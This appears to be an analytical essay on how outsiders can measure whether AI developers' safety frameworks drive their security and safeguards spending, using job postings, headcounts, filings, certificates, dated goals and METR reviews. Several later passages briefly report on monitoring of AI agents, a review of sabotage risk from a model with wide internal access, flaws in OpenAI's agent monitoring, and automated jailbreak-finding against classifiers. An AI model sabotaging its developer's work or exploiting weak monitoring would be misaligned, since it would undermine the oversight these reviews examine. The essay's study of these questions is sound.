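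Nobody appears to have published a dated series of all security or safeguards roles at any of these companies. The closest figures cover only counterintelligence staff, who guard against spies and disloyal insiders. Reuters compiled the figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, and Ma (2026) reports them in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. According to Ma, Anthropic hired nine such people in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, and OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. It isn't certain that these are hires, because *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the same figures with a word for recruitment that could also cover advertisements.

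Anthropic's framework is a poor explanation for this rise. The ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, and the company loosened its commitments in February 2026, yet its counterintelligence hiring more than doubled that year. OpenAI's grew at almost the same rate under a different framework. Nvidia hired 16 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines and has no frontier model for such a framework to cover, was advertising for an intelligence officer in Taiwan.

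Fear of espionage is a better explanation. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for roles monitoring its own staff. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had been applying for its jobs. The best-known spying cases, at OpenAI and Nvidia, became public in October and November 2026, too late to explain much of the year's total. The European Code, which calls for signatories to plan for insider threats, may also have contributed.

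The advertisements also became more demanding, which does not show up in a count of postings. In early 2024, according to Huxiu, OpenAI sought an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, offering $140,000 to $275,000. In 2026 it advertised for a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, offering $230,400 to $500,000.

### Hiring after a breach

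Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) used job advertisements to test one of the rival explanations, that companies invest in security after an incident. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, they combined a list of reported US data breaches with a database of about 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020. Their sample had 1,435 organisations that suffered a breach and 87,628 that did not.

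The economists used difference-in-differences, which compares how hiring changed at breached firms with how it changed at the others over the same period. This removes trends that affect all firms and fixed differences between them. After a breach, firms were two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in a given month. The effect was strongest three months after the announcement. As a check, they repeated the test for breaches of physical records, such as lost paper files, and found no such effect.

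Their raw figures show why shares matter. Breached firms posted 31% more cybersecurity advertisements in the six months after a breach than in the six months before, but they also posted 26% more advertisements overall. Cybersecurity's share therefore rose by only about 4% relative to its earlier level.

Incidents lead to security hiring, but usually not much, so an ordinary breach would be a poor explanation for a rise that lasts for years. The two-point figure can't be applied directly to a frontier developer because it measures whether a firm advertises any cybersecurity job in a month, and a company that always has several open cannot score higher. Frontier developers also get far more attention than most firms in the sample, and Bana and colleagues found that breaches that drew heavy public attention shifted hiring towards cybersecurity and away from lawyers and public relations staff.

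Advertisements for lawyers and public relations staff can help tell the explanations apart. Breached firms also became about two percentage points more likely to advertise for these roles, and *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), an earlier version of the study, found that the public relations hiring came sooner. A safety framework gives a company little reason to hire publicists. If security advertisements rise a few months after a disclosed breach, and advertisements for publicists rise just before them, the breach is the more likely cause.

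The same method would be difficult to use on the frameworks because only a handful of developers have adopted one, and they chose when to do so, perhaps when they were planning to hire anyway. Bana and colleagues could treat the timing of a breach as close to random because firms don't control when hackers succeed.

### What postings miss

A job advertisement shows an intention to hire, but Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. Companies can also leave advertisements up when they are barely hiring, and *An economic geography dataset of U.S. skill specialization, relatedness, and complexity* (2026) reports that many US firms did so in 2020. Advertisements are still a fairly good guide to hiring across the whole economy, and *JobPulse* (2025) cites research that found a strong correlation between online postings and later hiring. They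 are less reliable for a single company with a few dozen security roles, because one listing that leads to ten hires could make a count of listings misleading.

Job postings miss some recruitment. 80,000 Hours says employers often tell it they want very experienced people but may not advertise for them. Companies also fill jobs through personal contacts, buy small firms for their staff, or move people between teams. Internal moves are a particular problem here because Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy worked largely by getting existing staff in different departments to prioritize the classifiers. If he is right, much of the policy's effect would not show up in job postings.

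Contractors are just as hard to see in job postings. When a company pays an outside firm to monitor its network, any advertisement appears under that firm's name. Bana and colleagues note that this probably makes their own estimate too low. Developers also differ in what they outsource. Epoch found 27 openings at xAI for people to produce or label training data, while its competitors had no dedicated roles for this work and tended to outsource it, so comparing careers pages would wrongly suggest that only xAI needed it.

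Job postings from Google and Meta are also hard to interpret because their AI teams sit inside much larger companies. Denain and Hutcheson could learn little about sales from Google DeepMind's postings because Google's existing sales staff sell its models. Google's security staff could likewise protect the models' weights without Google DeepMind posting a job. Counting all of Google's security postings would include jobs protecting email and advertising systems. For both companies, it is safer to count only postings that explicitly mention AI models and to treat the total as a minimum.

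AI now does some of the work that companies used to hire people for. Anthropic's advertisement for an internal-risk investigator requires candidates to use Claude to speed up their investigations, according to Huxiu. Antipov (2026) reported in *Счёт 27:9 не в пользу людей* that Anthropic's coding tool had displaced junior programmers in the company's hiring. SiliconANGLE reported that the share of cybersecurity advertisements across the G7 that list AI skills doubled in a year to 28.5%. If one investigator with Claude can handle what once took three, a developer could do more security work while advertising fewer jobs. Flat or falling numbers of job postings from 2026 onwards are therefore weaker evidence against a rise in investment than they would have been in 2023.

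## Security headcount and spending

To judge whether investment rose, outsiders need to know how many people already do the work and what it costs, as well as whom a company wants to hire. Sources include company statements, profiles on professional networks such as LinkedIn, press estimates and filings with securities regulators. Every headcount discussed below dates from after September 2023, when Anthropic published its first safety policy, so none provides a pre-policy baseline.

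### Whom to count

A count of security staff should include security engineers, insider-risk investigators and the people who run access controls on model weights, but not engineers who build security products for customers. A count of safeguards staff should include the people who build and run classifiers, test them for jailbreaks and investigate suspicious accounts. Neither count should include alignment researchers, who study how to make models pursue the goals people intend. But press estimates of "safety" staff often include them and may leave out security engineers.

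People who split their time are harder to count. According to Karnofsky, engineers in other departments did much of the work on Anthropic's classifiers, and a count by team would miss them. A count in full-time equivalents would include them, adding 0.2 for an engineer who spends a fifth of the week on classifiers, but only the company has the records to do this.

### What to divide by

A headcount, like a count of job postings, needs a denominator. The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion, as these invented figures for one developer show.

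| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safeguards staff | 60 | 210 | Up |
| Share of all staff (1,000, then 4,000) | 6% | 5.3% | Down |
| Share of technical staff (400, then 1,200) | 15% | 17.5% | Up |
| Staff per $1 billion of revenue ($1 billion, then $20 billion) | 60 | 10.5 | Down |
| Staff per unit of computing power (1 unit, then 10) | 60 | 21 | Down |

The definition of security and safeguards work affects the result as much as the choice of denominator. Suppose that 40 of the 60 people in 2024, and 60 of the 210 in 2026, worked on protections that the framework calls for, while the rest dealt with problems such as financial scams and customer data. The share of technical staff doing framework work would have halved, from 10% to 5%, but the company could still truthfully announce that security and safeguards had taken a growing share of its engineers.

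Technical staff is probably the best denominator for security headcount. The surge in sales hiring that Epoch AI found at Anthropic and OpenAI distorts any share of total staff, as it does any share of job postings. Revenue is worse, because a set of weights doesn't become twenty times harder to guard when the company earns twenty times as much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, so a security team would have had to grow by the same percentage in three months to keep its ratio to revenue.

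Revenue makes more sense as a comparison for safeguard spending, since more customers mean more suspicious conversations to review. Computing power has some merit as a comparison for both security and safeguard spending, because a developer that runs its models in more data centres has more copies of the weights to protect and more use to monitor. The legal or finance department might be a better comparison than any of these, because it also grows with the company, but a safety framework gives the company little reason to expand it.

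### What companies have said

Anthropic told Axios in July 2026 that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. It did not define this group or give its total headcount. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026) had put the total at about 2,000 in February. "Hundreds" could mean 200 to 900 people, which would be 10% to 45% of 2,000, though the company had probably grown by July. The statement shows that Anthropic was spending a substantial amount on safety in some broad sense, but not whether that amount was rising.

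The most direct attempt to get numbers is a company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked each developer for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on its safety research teams, counting each person once, and asked them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as jailbreak prevention and classifiers, from more fundamental research. The answers would have largely separated safeguards from alignment, but left out most security engineers.

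In response to the survey, OpenAI listed teams and projects, including Preparedness and dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, its frontier red team and safeguards, and Meta named a preparedness team and an AI security team. None of the three gave a number. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company that did, reporting "10+" people working on jailbreak prevention, classifiers and similar controls. However, Z.ai has no published safety framework, so the claim that safety policies drive spending doesn't apply to it. xAI did not return the survey, and the institute's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

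OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has initially committed $25 billion to two areas, health and "technical solutions to AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI did not say how much would go to each area. Resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. Grants to outside groups don't pay for guarding OpenAI's weights or running its classifiers, so they shouldn't count as security or safeguard spending.

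### Profiles and press estimates

Workforce trackers such as Revelio Labs can estimate a team's size from the job histories people post online. Revelio's counts showed steep growth in counterintelligence staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Because job histories include dates, a researcher could also estimate a team's size before a policy existed. But many engineers at these companies have the title "member of technical staff", which could describe someone who hardens servers or someone who trains models. Counterintelligence staff also have good reasons to keep their profiles vague. Counts based on profiles therefore probably understate security headcount, and an increase could partly reflect people updating their profiles.

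The best-known press estimate is by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. Her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), argued that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful models. She called her figures a rough estimate. The news digest Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives them as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, and reports that Olson did not disclose her counting method or define a safety role. Mentat mentions no reply from the companies.

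The companies behind the 3.4% figure differ widely. Mentat puts OpenAI's team at about 200 people and xAI's at two or three. If those numbers are part of Olson's total, they leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, yet four months later Anthropic alone claimed hundreds. Anthropic may have hired quickly in between, but it more likely used a broader definition, perhaps one that includes the analysts who investigate abuse. The percentage also depends on which employees are counted in the denominator. If half of the 11,000 were technical staff, the 373 people would make up 6.8% of them.

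Mentat adds that the trend makes Olson's count more troubling, because OpenAI was planning to expand while safety's share of staff stayed in the low single digits. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, reported the plan three days after the column, and Evans (2026) writes that OpenAI would grow from 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year. About 200 safety staff would be 4.4% of 4,500 people but 2.5% of 8,000, and OpenAI would need about 156 more to keep the share constant. However, Evans writes that the expansion covers every function, which presumably includes safety. A trend can't be established from one count, so Mentat's claim is a prediction that a second count could test.

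Some press figures have even less evidence behind them. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) relied on one former researcher for its report that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. A former colleague may well have better information about such a team than any database contains. But even an exact count would provide little evidence about security engineers, because it covers long-term safety research.

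*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications rather than people. It used an AI model to classify the titles of each company's research outputs as safety or not, then estimated how the safety share changed over time. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with the other two companies, since a paper index is more inclusive than the front page of a company's website. The method takes little effort, is repeatable, and can cover the period before the frameworks existed. It can't measure security, because companies publish very little about how they protect their weights, and it would only capture safeguards work that results in a paper.

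AI agents make headcounts less informative, just as they do job postings. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If a security team used agents at that rate, its headcount would leave out most of the hours worked, although an agent-hour may be worth much less than a human one. Wilmers and colleagues also found employees throughout the company building tools to monitor their agents. Some of that work may protect Anthropic's systems even though the people doing it have no security title.

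### What a stock-market filing adds

Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the public in the United States, on October 26, 2026. By late November it was a public company worth about $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). An S-1 includes audited financial statements, which are more reliable than a remark to a reporter. But auditors don't check the company's description of its safety work, and American accounting rules don't require companies to report security or safeguard spending separately. Companies usually report broad categories such as research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. A security engineer's pay could fall under research or administration, and the cost of running a classifier could fall under the cost of serving customers.

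Mowshowitz begins with ten takeaways from the filing, which cover the company's cash, computing commitments and control. None includes a figure for staff or spending on security or safeguards. Because he was looking closely at how Anthropic treats safety, he would probably have highlighted such a figure, so its absence is some evidence that the filing doesn't contain one.

Security and safeguards staff probably cost Anthropic a small share of its revenue. If it employs 300 of them at $275,000 each, in line with the salaries it advertised for safeguards analysts, their pay would total $82.5 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, so these salaries would be roughly 0.12% of revenue. Even if shares, contractors and software made the true cost ten times as high, it would be about 1.2%. The company also had $131 billion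 on hand. Money was therefore unlikely to be the main constraint in 2026, which fits Karnofsky's view that the policy worked by changing what people focused on. If he is right, even accurate budget figures would leave out much of the policy's effect.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a registration statement once it takes effect. This liability makes precise facts, such as the number of employees, more trustworthy than they would be in a blog post. It adds less credibility to phrases like "our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", which appears on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), because a court would struggle to call such a phrase false. The cover also states that the preliminary information is incomplete and may change, and that the Securities and Exchange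 Commission has not vouched for its accuracy, so anyone quoting the filing should use the final version and check whether the passage changed. The cover's description of the company's public purpose, for instance, is the same in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later.

Anthropic's legal structure is another possible cause of the spending. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in its case the responsible development of advanced AI. Its directors could cite that duty to justify an expensive safeguard even if no safety framework required it.

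If Anthropic tells investors that its reputation for safety attracts business customers, this supports customer demand as a rival explanation for its security and safeguard spending. Evidence tying specific contracts to specific controls would be stronger. A general statement would be weaker, because a company selling shares has an incentive to present its principles as good for business.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to "pay real costs for safety", to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. In February, when Anthropic was defending a new safety policy, it had the opposite incentive and emphasized what the old policy had achieved. A costly safeguard that it described the same way in the filing and in February would therefore be more believable than one it mentioned only in February.

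Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that have published audited accounts for years. Those accounts also cover search, advertising and social networks, so even a separate figure for security spending would mostly reflect the protection of those businesses. Anthropic's future annual reports should be more useful because nearly all of its business is AI. They are likely to give total staff and research spending, which would at least provide reliable totals for calculating security's share.

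### Promises of computing power

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI made the best-known resource promise. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team lasted less than a year and never received the promised resources, according to Lazzaro (2024), who cited reporting by Fortune.

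Outsiders could not check the pledge because OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor a schedule for giving the team its share. The share was also fixed at 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, so if the total had grown tenfold, the company could have met the pledge by giving the team 2% of the new total. Because the pledge ran for four years, OpenAI could also have provided almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule.

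The pledge was for alignment research and did not come from a safety framework, so it isn't a direct test of Anthropic's claim. It is still a reason for caution about Karnofsky's theory that a public goal backed by leadership creates pressure. OpenAI's leaders announced their goal publicly, yet the company apparently missed it. One likely reason is that nobody outside the company could see the shortfall until people with inside knowledge talked to the press.

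In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that between July 13 and 20, safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power and AI-driven research used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

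The 6% is more specific than "hundreds" of staff, but it covers only one week, so it can't show a trend. It is also a poor measure of security and safeguards. Access controls and egress limits use very little of this kind of computing power, and classifiers that check customers' conversations probably run on the computers that serve those customers, which a research figure would leave out. The 6% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power the company had secured.

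Outsiders can estimate a developer's total computing power from its chip purchases and data centres, but only the company knows how it divides that total between projects. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor key metrics such as how it divides its computing power. If the evaluators regularly publish the share that goes to safety, and say what it includes, outsiders could see whether that share rises as a model approaches a threshold.

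## Certificates, published goals and outside reviews

Certificates, published goals and outside reviews give some idea of what a developer achieves with the staff and money it puts into its protections. They differ in how much the person checking can see. An auditor sees the systems the company chose to include in the audit, a reader of a published goal sees the company's own progress report, and a few evaluators now see internal documents and tools.

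### What a certificate covers

Business customers often ask for one of these five. (Strictly, SOC 2 is an accountant's report and not a certificate, but companies display it in the same way.)

| Certificate | What the assessor checks | Who sets the scope | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether security controls are well designed on one date | The company | Usually only that the report exists; customers can request it in confidence |
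| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls also worked over a period of months | The company | As for Type I |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing information-security risks | The company | The certificate and its scope, but not the audit report |
| ISO 42001 | Whether it has a similar system for managing how it develops and uses AI | The company | As for ISO 27001 |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's security requirements | The provider, subject to government approval | A listing of the service, but not the detailed evidence |

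A certificate's scope matters more than its name. A developer could obtain a SOC 2 report on the chat product it sells to businesses while leaving out the network where it trains models and stores unreleased weights. The badge on its website would look the same either way, so a reader has to check the scope statement. If that statement doesn't mention the systems that hold the weights, the certificate is nearly worthless for judging weight security.

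The timing of certificates tends to track sales efforts. OpenAI described ChatGPT Enterprise as SOC 2 compliant at the product's launch in August 2023, about four months before it published its first safety framework. In April 2025, a month before activating ASL-3, Anthropic announced that government customers could use Claude on Google Cloud at FedRAMP's "High" level. But that approval covers Google's platform, so it is evidence about Google's controls more than Anthropic's. Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, announced in January 2025, fits its safety policy's timetable better, falling between the October 2024 revision and ASL-3. However, the standard only came out in December 2023 and certification takes time, so any company that wanted the certificate would have obtained it around then.

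Customers ask for certificates because they can't inspect every supplier themselves. An auditor's report saves a bank's purchasing department much of that work. US agencies generally can't use a cloud service until it has FedRAMP approval. Customer demand alone is therefore enough to predict that developers will get these certificates, about as confidently as anything in this field can be predicted, and safety frameworks add very little to the explanation.

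Security certificates and safety policies overlap in one place. The ASL-3 controls Anthropic planned in October 2024 included risk management "aligned with ISO 27001 standard". An ISO 27001 certificate would be some evidence that the company had done part of what its policy called for. It would be weak evidence that the company did so because of the policy, since thousands of companies with no model weights hold the same certificate.

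### The attackers that certificates leave out

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* has a more useful scale, which ranks protection by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 should stop ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

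None of the certificates in the table corresponds to a RAND level, so a company at SL2 and a company at SL4 could hold the same ones. An auditor might confirm that a company reviews access rights every quarter and logs every administrator's actions. Those controls would help against most of the attackers RAND describes, but the auditor does not try to copy the weights and would not usually have a state agency's skills for doing so.

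Anthropic's standard is hard to place on the RAND scale too. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, as SL3 does, but since May 2025 it has excluded sophisticated insiders. For more dangerous models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Because this is only an industry-wide recommendation, nobody can hold Anthropic to SL4, and a certificate wouldn't show whether the company had reached that level.

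Even within its scope, a certificate is reliable only if the auditor does the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer on Substack accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of giving customers invented evidence and drafting conclusions that auditors then approved with little checking. Delve denied this, saying that it only automates the preparation and that independent auditors write and issue the reports. The dispute concerned Delve's customers and does not in itself discredit large developers' certificates, but it is a reason to look up who the auditor was.

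### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is more relevant to whether safety policies drive security and safeguard spending, because Anthropic designed it as a new forcing function and cites the ASL-3 protections as its precedent. The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", according to the policy.

All the goals below concern security or safeguards. The outcomes come from the roadmap's log of updates and from Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the goals in their original wording.

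| Goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security:** choose and begin one to three "moonshot" projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed; the log entry is dated April 2 |
| **Security:** list what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved", after the change of date |
| **Security:** build a prototype that links a model's outputs to a specific set of weights | September 30, 2026 | Completed |
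| **Security:** make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
| **Safeguards:** write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29 |
| **Safeguards:** find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| **Safeguards:** investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | January 1, 2027 | Open |
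| **Both:** record all critical AI development work and use AI to check the records for threats | January 1, 2027 | Open |

By this record, Anthropic has not missed any security or safeguards goals, partly because it postponed one before it was due. On May 5, ten days before the deadline for the secure-environment study, Anthropic moved it back by four and a half months. It explained that it wanted the staff to work on the list of general security improvements instead, and that early discussions had left it sceptical about isolated networks within one to two years. These reasons are sensible, but a company can avoid missing deadlines by changing them in advance, so it is better to count changed dates separately than to count only failures.

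The study Anthropic eventually completed was also narrower than the project it had described. The plan included physical security to match the isolated networks, but in October Anthropic reported that it had not focused on physical controls and had spent most of its effort on prototype environments, to find out how much they would slow researchers down.

Readers should save dated copies of such pages. In May, Anthropic set a September 30 deadline for the moonshot work, but for part of the summer the main text of the roadmap gave the date as September 15. Anthropic corrected this in July as a typing error, and the May entry in the log confirms this. Someone who had seen only the wrong date would have wrongly reported a delay.

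### Hard goals and easy ones

A dated goal has an advantage over a certificate as evidence because it is a prediction that can turn out wrong. If a developer states in February what it will build by September, outsiders can check whether it did, and the developer can't choose the measure of success afterwards. The goal can also include work that no customer requires.

Meeting a published goal is stronger evidence that publication helped if the developer was unlikely to meet the goal anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 0.7 chance of reaching a hard goal on time if publishing it puts pressure on staff, and a 0.4 chance if publication makes no difference. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 and raises the probability that publication put pressure on staff from 50% to about 64%. For an easy goal, the chances might be 0.98 and 0.95, and success would raise that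 probability from 50% to about 51%.

Anthropic said it was "highly confident" that it would write the data-retention report and start the moonshot projects, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the fact that it did. It could hardly have failed the second stage of the data-retention goal either. It had promised that within six weeks of the report it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it did the latter.

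The jailbreak-finding goal was harder. Anthropic called it a research problem and had only "moderate confidence" in it, but finished it almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with entries to the bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions for each of three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks to months.

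This result is quantitative, but it has three weaknesses as evidence for the roadmap. First, Anthropic set the test, ran it and judged it. Second, the comparison was with the best single entry on each question, while the goal concerned the participants' collective abilities, which might include many different jailbreaks that the best entry did not use. Third, AI models became much better during 2026, and a company that already had classifiers to test might well have automated the testing anyway once the models were good enough, since an automated search takes less time than a bounty.

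The prototype that links outputs to weights is probably the best evidence among these examples. It checks that outputs come from the intended weights, which guards against an intruder secretly altering or replacing the model. Anthropic announced the project in April with a September deadline and met it. During the project, it also began signing all the model output that passes through its internal systems. Signing has so far revealed one harmless glitch. Business customers are unlikely to have asked for any of this. Fear of a well-resourced attacker could explain the work without a published goal, as it could explain the egress limits, but the September result closely matches the April text.

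The largest security goal is harder to judge. Anthropic wants to get "a large number of small things right" across the company, which sounds much like the unglamorous work that Karnofsky feared the old policy had crowded out. If so, the roadmap has corrected one of the old policy's faults, and the May decision to delay a moonshot in favour of this work supports that reading. But "a strong majority" of a list is a loose target. In October Anthropic also added data centre security and platform security to the goal, because it was building more data centres of its own. That part of the work would follow from the company's growth even without a roadmap.

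One of Anthropic's alignment goals falls outside security and safeguards but helps show how honestly the company grades itself. Anthropic promised to test its arguments about Claude's alignment thoroughly by October 1. On October 19 it admitted that it had tested them less extensively than intended, and retired the goal. It also dropped a routine check of training data because, it said, the check kept finding nothing new. Anthropic could have left out the admission about testing, so including it is some evidence of honest grading.

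The thresholds that make the goals urgent can also change. One of them concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, progress had to reach twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. By version 3.4, in July, it also had to reach twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without such help, which made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic may have wanted a better measure, but a reader who checks only whether the company has crossed the threshold would miss the change.

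Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its roadmap to avoid helping attackers or revealing intellectual property. It gives the full version to its board, its full-time employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of its directors. This does little to weaken Karnofsky's theory, since he thinks the pressure comes from colleagues who all know the goal. But some goals that influence what the company does could be in parts of the roadmap that the public can't read.

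### Reviewers who see unpublished evidence

Since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has also required Risk Reports, in which the company sets out how dangerous its models are and how well its protections work. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. METR read a fuller version than the public one.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the section on the danger that a model with wide access inside Anthropic might sabotage the company's work. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that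 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who reasoned correctly from the published report alone would therefore have overrated the monitoring. This matters for all the other public evidence too, because the company usually decides which facts to publish.

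The finding is better used to widen the range of an estimate of Anthropic's protections than to mark them all down by a fixed amount. The range should widen further on the unfavourable side when the company has chosen the examples. METR reviewed only one section of one report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe the exercise as fairly lightweight, with no evidence beyond the internal report. A developer may also have strengths that it keeps secret, because it has good reason not to describe its best defences to attackers.

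The review has limits as a source. Anthropic had the right to redact it or block its publication, but did neither, and METR says the company's feedback did not change its conclusions. Readers still can't see the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's account instead of Anthropic's.

Weak monitoring also does not show that Anthropic spent little on it, because the company might have spent heavily on something difficult. Similarly, agreement that the risk was low is no evidence that the protections had worked, since METR attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities.

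### When the private version is less certain

A second pair of METR reviews found a similar gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The published phrase was true, but it sounded more certain and reassuring than the analysis behind it.

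METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This complicates tests of whether thresholds drive investment, which usually look for a rise in effort as a model approaches a threshold. If the company and its reviewer can't agree whether a model has crossed the threshold, an outsider can't date when the model approached it with much precision.

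Even people with full access to a company's safeguards can misjudge them, just as outsiders can. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed at the time. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk upward.

In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, and agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's claim that its safety policy drove its spending could likewise be right, even though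 the company has offered little proof of it. The lack of proof is a reason to look for other evidence and does not show that the policy had no effect.

### How much the reviewers may see, and publish

Reviewers' access has grown. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, for a review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that were missing from the public text. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, with company laptops and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

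Reviewers' greater access has not led to more public evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because, it said, the material could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A review without such a list deserves less weight. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

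Other developers have also given outside reviewers access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided METR with internal models and unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. xAI did not take part. METR reported that, with a few stated exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a separate exercise in October, METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed them, but METR had not checked the fixes when Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) appeared.

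An ISO auditor works to a settled standard but may never look at the model weights. METR's reviews cover the dangers that frameworks are about, but there is no settled standard for them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Two competent reviewers might read the same internal documents and disagree, and readers would have no agreed test for deciding between them.

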